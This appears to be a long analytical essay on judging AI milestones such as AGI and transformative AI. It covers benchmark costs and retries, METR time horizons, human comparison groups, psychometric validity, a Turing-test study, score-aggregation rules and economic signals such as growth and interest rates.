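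More money often buys a higher score. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 per cent of the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.81 a puzzle. With a harness from the company Poetiq, which made the model keep revising its answers, it solved 54 per cent at $31 a puzzle. Someone who quotes only the second score leaves out that it cost 38 times as much. Astra, however, scored higher with the cheaper harness, so testers can't assume that the most expensive run shows a model at its best. They have to try several settings and report all of them.

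Repeated attempts raise scores too. The older ARC puzzles allow two attempts at each puzzle. If a system has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, a second attempt would raise that to 75 per cent if attempts were independent, but they rarely are. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it would score 50 per cent with one attempt and 58 per cent with two, and it couldn't get above 67 per cent with any number of attempts.

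Whether to allow retries depends on whether the user would notice a failure. A programmer can run a test, see that the code doesn't work and ask again, so a system can be useful even if its first attempt fails. A patient who gets wrong advice about a dose may have no way to tell. When a system is compared with people, both should get the same number of attempts. The human testers for ARC-AGI-3 had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level.

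### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon measures AI models against the time people take to do the same tasks. METR pays people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and works out how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to half.

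A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster. METR also counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

METR's human times come from skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average. They start each task without prior knowledge of the project, as a new employee or freelancer would, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The times include only successful attempts, as in the ARC-AGI-3 baseline.

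METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Once two points on it are known, the rest follows. Write the odds of success as *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 50 per cent gives odds of 1, 80 per cent gives 4 and 90 per cent gives 9. Then

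horizon at success rate *p* = (50 per cent horizon) ÷ (odds)^*k*,

where *k* is a number that depends on the model.

A model might have a horizon of 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, and 720 ÷ 70 is about 10.3, so 4^*k* is about 10.3 and *k* is about 1.68. At 90 per cent, the horizon is 720 ÷ 9^1.68, or about 18 minutes. The same model could therefore be described as able to do 12-hour tasks or as too unreliable for half-hour tasks, depending on the success rate required.

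The table adds GPT-5, using METR's figures as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The first two rows are the starting figures and the last two come from the formula.

| Success rate | Imaginary model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 29 seconds |

At 50 per cent the imaginary model's horizon is five times as long as GPT-5's, but at 90 per cent it is only twice as long. At 99 per cent GPT-5 comes out ahead, which is probably nonsense, because that result applies the formula far outside the range of the figures it was based on. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 per cent, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

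Even the 18-minute figure is uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that is 90 per cent reliable at one point in that range should be almost as reliable throughout it, so the true figure for the imaginary model could be a few minutes or half an hour. Fithian also finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

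If a criterion requires 90 per cent success, testers should check directly whether the system reaches that rate on many tasks of the relevant length. The 50 per cent horizon is most useful for following a trend, because it is the easiest point to estimate. It is rarely suitable for deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised.

### METR's figures for late 2026

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizons of leading models on largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 per cent success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour.

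METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for models. Results from the old set were unreliable above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Most of the human times for long tasks were also estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the old set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

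The trend is easier to believe than any single figure, since a mistake that affects every model in the same way doesn't change the doubling time. But the trend covers only one kind of work, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and a computer can usually mark them. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models score philosophical arguments, a task with no answer key, the models did worse than people.

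Even in programming, results depend on how the work is marked. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for a well-known benchmark. The changes passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger in real research work. OpenAI and Google have published time horizons for their own staff's tasks. At 80 per cent success, Naam finds that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates are partly extrapolated, because Naam derives them from the models' scores on a general index of ability. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible as set, as Naam discusses. These problems could shrink the gap, but they would have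 to be very large to close it. A horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks is strong evidence of what a system can do in well-specified software work, but it does little to show that the system can replace a researcher for three days.

### Which people, and which of their results

The choice of comparison group alone can reverse a verdict. None of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Whether those two models were "as good as a human professional" therefore depends on whether the professional is a contractor or an employee.

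Testers need to specify how they summarise the human results as well as which group they tested, because they can summarise the same results in several ways. Suppose ten people try a game level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, and a system then finishes it in 60.

- Against the best person, who took 20, the system needed three times as many actions.
- Against the median of those who finished, which is 35, it was still well behind.
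- Against all ten people, it did better than the median, since most of them never finished.

Each of these human comparisons is legitimate. The median of everyone who tried is the natural choice for "as good as a typical person", but it can be a low bar if the testers recruited people who weren't interested. The ARC Prize Foundation threw out sessions in which people skipped quickly from game to game, which is reasonable as long as somebody writes the exclusion rule before seeing the machine's score. The best of ten is closer to what an organisation gets when it can choose whom to ask.

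People also need a fair chance. They should see the same instructions as the system, have enough time, and earn more for doing well at what the score measures.

### A checklist for testers

Testers should settle the conditions below in writing before the first run. The right-hand column lists signs that something has gone wrong. An outsider can often spot these signs in a published result.

| Condition to fix | What to write down | Warning sign |
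|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Where they come from and who has seen them | The model uses details that nobody gave it. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the number codes for colours in ARC's older puzzles when the prompt had not supplied them |
| Model settings | The exact version, and how much it may reason | The announcement gives the best of several settings and omits the others |
| Harness | What the system remembers between steps, and who built the software | The system does well only on tasks that the harness's designers had seen, or two scores in a comparison come from different harnesses |
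| Tools | What the system and the people may each use | One side can run programs and the other has no pencil |
| Spending | A limit per task, and whether people's wages set it | The score was still climbing when the money ran out |
| Attempts | How many each side gets, and who picks the answer that counts | A report compares a system's best attempt with a person's first |
| Success rate | The rate the decision needs, with enough tasks to measure it | A time horizon appears without a rate, or the rate lies beyond anything the testers measured |
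| Comparison group | Who the people are, how testers recruit and pay them, and how failures count | The report refers only to "humans", or leaves out the people who gave up |
| Marking | Who or what decides that a piece of work is acceptable | Work passes an automatic check, but practitioners would send it back |

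## Reading uneven abilities and combining them into one verdict

A milestone such as AGI covers a wide range of abilities, but even a carefully run test covers only a handful of tasks. A judge therefore has to infer abilities from those tasks and then combine them into a single yes or no. Both steps are fairly reliable when judging people, but much less so when judging machines.

### What a test measures in people and in machines

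In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look unrelated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single shared factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists call this factor *g*, for general intelligence, and disagree about whether it is a real capacity of the mind or only a summary of the scores. Either way, an employer who gives applicants a half-hour reasoning test learns something about how they would do on other tests.

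That inference relies on construct validity, which means that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people outside the field care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular benchmark. A model can score well without that ability if test questions leak into its training data, so Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, advise evaluators to reword the questions or ask similar new ones.

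Comparing people with machines also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test works in the same way for both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition. If *X* is the score, *ξ* the true level of the ability and *g* the group, a test is invariant when

distribution of *X* given *ξ* and *g* = distribution of *X* given *ξ*.

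Once you know how able someone is, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. A history exam in English breaks this rule if some candidates are still learning English, because it also tests their English. A learner will get a lower mark than a fluent speaker who knows the same history.

A memory test can measure learning in people but something closer to copying in language models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. In one test, people try to learn a list of 16 words over five rounds. They recalled about seven words in the first round and roughly one and a half more with each round after that. The models produced 13.5 words in the first round and then got slightly worse. The list stayed in their input the whole time, so they could copy it.

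Personality tests transfer even less well. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks about personality and attitudes to risk. Between 81 and 90 per cent of the differences between models came from a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question. In people the figure was 9 to 16 per cent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes indicated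 the opposite. Ability tests are less prone to this problem because their questions have right answers, which a model is unlikely to find often just by agreeing.

### Why a shared factor doesn't rule out gaps

AI scores also rise together, and appear to do so more strongly than human scores. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But these results may not mean that a few tests can stand for many in machines as well.

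But models aren't a random sample. Developers build each one to beat the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything, which pushes all the correlations up. Kearns finds that the dominant factor largely reflects model size and disappears in an analysis that treats size separately. The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer reports that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among the reasoning models that followed. There were only four of those reasoning models, so the fall could be chance.

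Even if there is a strong general factor, models can have very uneven abilities, because the correlations behind it compare models with one another, not with people. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on proofs, and 10, 14 and 18 on reading charts. The two tests correlate perfectly, yet every model is excellent at proofs and poor at charts.

Psychologists' groupings of abilities may not carry over either. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tests into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and checked whether, for a new family of models, scores on some tests in a group helped to predict scores on the others. The groups gave no reliable advantage. About 15 per cent of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. The method had some sensitivity, since in simulations it usually detected groupings as strong as those in one of the human samples. However,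 the study included no closed commercial models, and its direct comparison with people was inconclusive.

People and machines can also get the same low mark for different reasons. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid opening the same empty box twice. People struggle to remember where they have looked, and with a record of their moves, the 11 human testers scored 98 out of 100. Models had that record from the start, but GPT-5 scored 63 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 99 when the picture came with a text description. A psychologist who saw only the 63 might diagnose a poor memory, when the model's trouble was in using the picture.

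A better formula for adding up scores can't fix all this. Until someone shows that a machine's performance on some memory or reasoning tasks predicts its performance on others, a tester needs many more tasks for each faculty than they would for a person, and has to look at the errors as well as the total score.

### A Turing test in 2025

The Turing test is the oldest example of a test whose meaning depends on who takes it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games.

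All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given some background such as recent news. In some games they were also given the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and usually answers in fewer than five words.

| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
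| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored above that in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the actual people. ELIZA was included as a check, because it would have scored about 50 per cent if interrogators had been guessing or not paying attention.

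Whether GPT-4.5 also passed without the persona depends on the pass mark. Interrogators identified the human correctly in 64 per cent of those games, within the 70 per cent limit Turing forecast in 1950. But 64 per cent is better than guessing, and the students in particular could tell the model from a person. Turing meant his figure as a prediction, not a pass mark, so Jones and Bergen are right to use the stricter standard, under which a model passes only if interrogators can't tell it from a person.

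The result is good evidence that a model can stand in for a stranger during a short chat, which matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of short chats. The result is much weaker evidence about intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the better signs of a real person, and the model's persona included an instruction not to have expansive knowledge of the world. Turing's imaginary machine likewise made deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass as human.

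Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is. They don't accept that the models won through superficial tricks alone, because the machine had to seem more human than a particular real person to win each game. This only partly answers the objection, since a convincing style may be what makes the machine seem more human. Winning a five-minute game also doesn't show that a model would pass a harder version, such as the two-hour test in Metaculus's question about general AI.

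### Hard mathematics and a company handbook

AI clearly had intellectual achievements by 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored close to full marks on a benchmark of very hard mathematics and helped solve long-standing open problems.

The same generation of models still struggles with much more ordinary work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* pages include rankings from the company's own tests. The best model scored about 72 per cent on reasoning about charts and other graphics, and the top score for following a 100-page company handbook while doing office tasks was about 52 per cent. Surge AI sells services to AI developers, and its rankings don't reveal how well people would do, so these figures show that models have room to improve but don't measure how they compare with people. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work also suggests that they struggle with ordinary work.

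Lists of AI's everyday weaknesses go out of date quickly. *Do we already have AGI?*, which Todd wrote when GPT-5.4 was current, named several things that AI did worse than almost anyone, including managing a job that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and judging how confident to be in a statement. Todd also noted that leading models couldn't beat children at *Pokémon*. GPT-6 Astra has since finished *Portal* on its own, so the remark about games needs checking again, but the bathroom example probably still holds.

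Part of the explanation may be that a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof. A system can therefore keep trying until a proof passes, and developers can train models on the result. No comparable check exists for whether a system followed the handbook sensibly. Whatever the cause, a judge with both results needs a rule for combining them.

### Ten domains and one total

The best-known rule is to average scores across abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human mental abilities, and give each domain up to 10 points. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

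| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

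GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. Proving a famous conjecture would add nothing on this scale, because a system that is good at school algebra and calculus already gets the same 10 points. The cap is deliberate, and it is sensible if the aim is to measure breadth. Without it, a system could earn enough points in one domain to score as high as a well-educated adult while being unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

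The equal weights are harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to favour breadth, but accept that other weights would be reasonable. Counting mathematics twice would raise GPT-5's total to 61, and counting memory storage twice would lower it to 52.

"A Definition of AGI" also warns that the total could mislead. A system with 90 points overall but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, which would limit it severely. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile with the total, but most people who quote "57 per cent" leave the profile out.

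In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have clearly improved at reasoning since GPT-5. The three points GPT-5 lost in that domain were on tasks that involve working out an unstated rule, and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Hendrycks and colleagues place in the same domain, are tasks of that kind. ARC Prize now reports that GPT-6 scores 95 per cent or higher on all three generations of its puzzles, though the newest result depends heavily on the harness. Full marks for reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. Most of the missing points are in memory, vision and speed, and AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* identifies visual processing and learning continually from experience as the hardest problems left. Anyone who quotes a total for a late-2026 model should be able to show who tested it in those domains.

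### Levels and percentiles

Google DeepMind has proposed two schemes, neither of which adds up points. *Levels of AGI* ranks a system against people skilled at each task. As Todd explains it, a system that matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks is "competent" AGI, and one that matches the 90th is "expert" AGI. A 2025 update of the paper still put the leading systems one level below competent, at "emerging". With this scheme, a judge can record partial progress, which a yes-or-no definition doesn't allow. But the scheme doesn't specify how many tasks a system can fail and still qualify as covering "a wide range".

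DeepMind's 2026 framework gives a system a percentile for each of ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three invented systems and have not published a profile of a real one. One obstacle is that good tests barely exist for some faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers think a system below the median in even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work, while one above the median in all ten should do well in many settings.

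Few adults would score above the median in all ten faculties, even though that standard sounds like a description of an ordinary, reasonably capable adult. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The shared factor then explains 55 per cent of the variation, which is normal for people, and only one person in eleven beats the median in every faculty. Under the same assumptions, even a floor at the 10th percentile in all ten would exclude about four adults in ten. Because people's abilities are uneven too, a rule that tolerates no weakness sets a bar well above "as capable as a typical person".

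### Penalising imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages because they let a strength make up for any weakness, however bad. The alternative is a family of averages that can be made more or less forgiving. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls this a measure of coherence. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24 per cent. Both figures are based on an earlier version of the ten-domain scores, in which GPT-5's total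 was 58.

These figures penalize gaps as intended, but zeros cause a problem. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16 because the method replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down. The 16 therefore depends on the size of that number, which is chosen for computational reasons and doesn't measure GPT-5's abilities.

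The strict averages are also sensitive to small changes in very low scores. Fourati imagines a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 per cent. With the published scores, the ordinary mean rises from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean rises from 0 to 54. Perhaps a little memory is worth that much, but a tester would want to be very sure that the score of 30 was accurate.

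Fourati supports the measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. This is weak evidence, because nothing links the two scales. GPT-6 has since scored about 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but a coherence score that high would require strong results in nearly every domain, and nobody has reported them.

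### One profile under several rules

One hypothetical system reaches 100 per cent of the human standard in eight domains and zero in the other two. Another reaches 60 per cent in all ten. The table shows the result for both systems under each rule, with "most domains" meaning at least six out of ten at the full human standard.

| Rule | Eight at 100, two at 0 | All ten at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 80 | 60 |
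| Coherence score, with the floor for zeros | 28 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 60 |
| Most domains at the human standard | Pass | Fail |

The mean and the "most domains" rule favour the uneven system, and the other three favour the dull one, even though the measurements are the same. A company could therefore announce "80 per cent of the way to AGI" and a critic could answer "zero" from the same test results.

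If the two weak domains scored 1 instead of 0, the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 40, and if they scored 10, it would rise to 63. Even with scores of 10, the ordinary mean would rise only from 80 to 82. A judge who uses a strict rule such as the geometric mean therefore has to measure the weak domains far more precisely than the strong ones, but testers usually put most of their effort into whatever the system does best.

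### When a strength can make up for a gap

The rules differ because they rest on different assumptions about how work uses abilities. If every job needed just one of the ten abilities, and each was needed equally often, the uneven system could do 80 per cent of jobs, which is equal to its mean score. If every job needed all ten, the system could do none, and a score of zero would be fair.

Most work is somewhere in between. If each job needed two abilities, picked at random, the uneven system could do 62 per cent of jobs. With three it could do 47 per cent, and with five only 22 per cent. Real jobs don't pick abilities at random, but the calculation shows how quickly two gaps rule out more jobs as each job needs more abilities. It also means that people can investigate how many abilities a typical job combines, instead of only arguing about formulas.

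A system's strengths can fairly offset its weaknesses when a person can do the parts it does badly. A mathematician who wants help with proofs can use a system that is bad at reading charts and read the charts herself. The same weakness is more serious if the system has to work alone, because nobody is there to make up for it. Weaknesses should therefore count more heavily when judging a milestone that requires autonomy than when judging one that requires only usefulness.

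Workarounds make this harder to judge. Developers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by including a huge record of earlier work in its input, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. That is too harsh as a general rule, because people also write things down to make up for poor memory, and employers accept it. A workaround should be judged by whether it still works at the scale of the job. Hendrycks and colleagues expect very long inputs to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks, and a tester can check that by setting a task that lasts for weeks.

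A missing ability should block a verdict of AGI only if most adults have it, a large share of ordinary work depends on it, and no workaround has succeeded in realistic conditions. Memory storage would qualify, but musical judgement wouldn't. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing as many points as memory storage, although a deaf accountant can do the whole job and one who forgot every client overnight could do very little of it. The criterion has to list the blocking abilities before the test, because anyone can find a missing ability in a system they dislike.

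Averaging a system's scores across abilities makes no sense for deciding on safety precautions, whether the average is high or low. A system that can engineer a pandemic pathogen is dangerous even if it has no long-term memory and can't hear. Hendrycks and colleagues list "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" as separate milestones that could arrive before or after AGI. Precautions should depend on the system's score on the dangerous ability, and its weaknesses matter only if they would stop someone from using that ability.

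### Whether people are the right yardstick

Every scheme here takes human abilities as its template, and Sühr and colleagues think this is a mistake. Psychologists design a test for a particular population and check that it works there. A language model can get a score on that test without having the trait the test measures in people. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for AI from scratch, based on whatever traits turn out to explain how AI systems behave.

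The evidence on personality tests and on the structure of AI scores makes this a serious objection. The templates are also biased, because a list of ten human faculties leaves no room for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that machines already have some of these, such as sensing distance with lasers. They also expect some parts of human thinking to prove unimportant for machines.

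The reply is that AGI and human-level AI are defined by comparison with people, so a test with no human reference could describe an AI system perfectly and still not show whether it had reached either milestone. Burnell and colleagues also try to measure what a system accomplishes while staying neutral about how it does so. If a system and a sample of adults each write the same 40 business letters and recipients prefer the system's, that result is about the letters and holds even if nothing in the system resembles human verbal ability.

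The objection and the reply are compatible as long as the judge is careful about the claim. A fair test is enough to show that a system did better than 70 per cent of adults on a set of tasks. To claim that its reasoning is at the 70th percentile, the judge also needs evidence that the tasks measure the same thing in the system as in people, and Sühr and colleagues are right that people usually skip that step. Judging whether AI is transformative doesn't require measuring it against human abilities, because the definition depends on what happens to society.

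This is a reason to base a verdict about professional work on whole jobs rather than separate abilities. The example criterion does this by requiring a system to pass in at least 16 of 20 occupations. Each occupation already combines memory, judgement and communication in roughly the proportions the work demands, so nobody has to choose weights for them. A lack of lasting memory would make a system fail only the occupations whose tasks depend on it. The rule still allows four failures, which could all be in similar occupations. The organisers should therefore publish the results for all 20, so that employers in those four know not to rely on the verdict.

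## Looking for effects in work, the economy and science

A judge who distrusts test scores can look for real-world effects instead. If an AI system matches people, somebody should be using it to do people's work, and the results should eventually show up in wages, output or discoveries. Such effects are a useful cross-check for a milestone of ability, such as AGI, and the main evidence for transformative AI.

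### What transformative AI means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to focus on AI's largest possible effects and leave aside debates such as whether machines could be conscious. The short definition is AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left a lot to judgement and added a longer definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of three descriptions.

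| Description | What a judge has to establish |
|---|---|
| AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with such a change | An ability, and history's view of the technology |
| AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages | An ability and a price |
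| Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a change | An effect |

The middle description doesn't require any effect. An AI that could do half the world's paid work at a competitive price would meet it on the day it was finished, even if workplaces hadn't changed. Karnofsky expected such a system to transform the economy, and thought that anything that met the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, but granted that neither strictly implies the other. People who cite Karnofsky may therefore disagree about whether to look for an ability or an upheaval. Karnofsky used the longer definition when forecasting at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, so anyone who scores that forecast should use it too.

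The choice between counting jobs and counting wages also matters, because office workers in rich countries earn a large share of the world's wages but are a small share of its workers. AI that works only on computers could therefore pass the wage test long before the jobs test. The milestone is also broader than AGI, since a system that greatly accelerated one important science would qualify even if it could do little else.

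People often take "transformative" to mean a much smaller change than the definition requires. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. The ordinary business use of the word probably contributed. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that consultants were already describing how AI transforms companies, and that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution. It also shows that an effect can depend on more than technology. For example, governments with enough money could already build AI surveillance that might permanently weaken dissent, but whether they did depended mainly on politics.

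Later writers replaced the comparison with a growth rate. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether AI could bring "explosive growth", meaning that world output grows by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 3 per cent, the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 per cent in less than three. Anyone can check a growth rate, but this one leaves out some of what Karnofsky had in mind. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would change history without raising growth. The Industrial Revolution would not meet this threshold either, since British output per person grew by well under 1 per cent a year during its early decades.

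### Signs in the economic statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked how anyone would notice such an acceleration coming. He considered whether growth could keep speeding up as computing improves. The answer depends on how easily machines can replace people. If a factory needs one worker for every machine, cheaper machines soon stop raising output, because workers run short. If machines can replace the workers, they can also build more machines, and the size of the population no longer limits output.

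In the second case, the national accounts should show productivity growth speeding up, capital taking a rising share of income at labour's expense, and information technology making up a growing share of capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising, but too slowly to bring a singularity for many decades, and he concluded that one was not near. His data came from before the spread of language models, so the result is a baseline for comparison and has no bearing on the systems of 2026. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because labour's share of American income fell in the 2000s, when no AI system could have been responsible.

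Real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation, may move earlier because they depend on what people expect. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument from a standard equation in economics,

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their spending, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1 per cent and *θ* is 1. If people expect growth of 2 per cent, the rate should be 3 per cent, and if they expect 10 per cent it should be 11. Someone who is about to become rich has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. So does someone who expects AI to kill everyone, which means that rates should rise under either prospect. Long-term rates were low at the time, and the three economists concluded that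 investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

Judging AI progress by interest rates amounts to polling investors, and the forecasting record gives little reason to think they saw that progress more clearly than other people. Rates also rise when governments run large deficits or when companies borrow heavily to build data centres, even if the data centres turn out to be useless.

Growth figures have the same weakness. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss some of the value created by companies such as Nvidia that design chips and pay others to make them. Correcting the error would raise AI's measured contribution, but the missing value comes from selling chips, however buyers use them. A judge who wants to know whether AI is doing people's work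 has to separate the money spent on building AI from the gains from using it.

### Why growth confirms late

An economy's growth goes up and down by itself, so a judge needs several years of figures to be sure that the average has changed. Suppose growth averages 2 per cent with a typical variation of two points from year to year, and AI permanently raises the average to 4 per cent. After *n* years, the standard error of the average, which measures how far chance alone is likely to have shifted it, is 2 ÷ √*n*. Statisticians usually want a change of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. The rise of two points reaches that level when

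2 = 2 × (2 ÷ √*n*),

which gives *n* = 4.

Four years is optimistic. At that point the measured rise is as likely to be below two points as above, so half the time the evidence would still be too weak. The calculation also assumes the old average is known. If the judge has to estimate it from the previous ten years, the wait is nearly seven years. Even with the old average known, a permanent rise of one point would take 16 years to confirm, whereas growth of 30 per cent would stand out in the first year.

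Economic growth is a good test for the explosive version of transformative AI but a poor one for anything milder. A judge who found a lasting rise of two percentage points in the growth rate would still have to rule out other causes, such as cheaper energy or a change in how statisticians measure output.

### Giving AI the job

A quicker way to look for effects is to give a system real work and see whether the people who asked for it can use the result. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with his own job in February 2026 and explains why in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). OpenAI's GDPval, an expensive benchmark of tasks from many occupations, was supposed to show how well AI did real work. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI remained small. Ho suspected that benchmarks can only include tidy, self-contained tasks.

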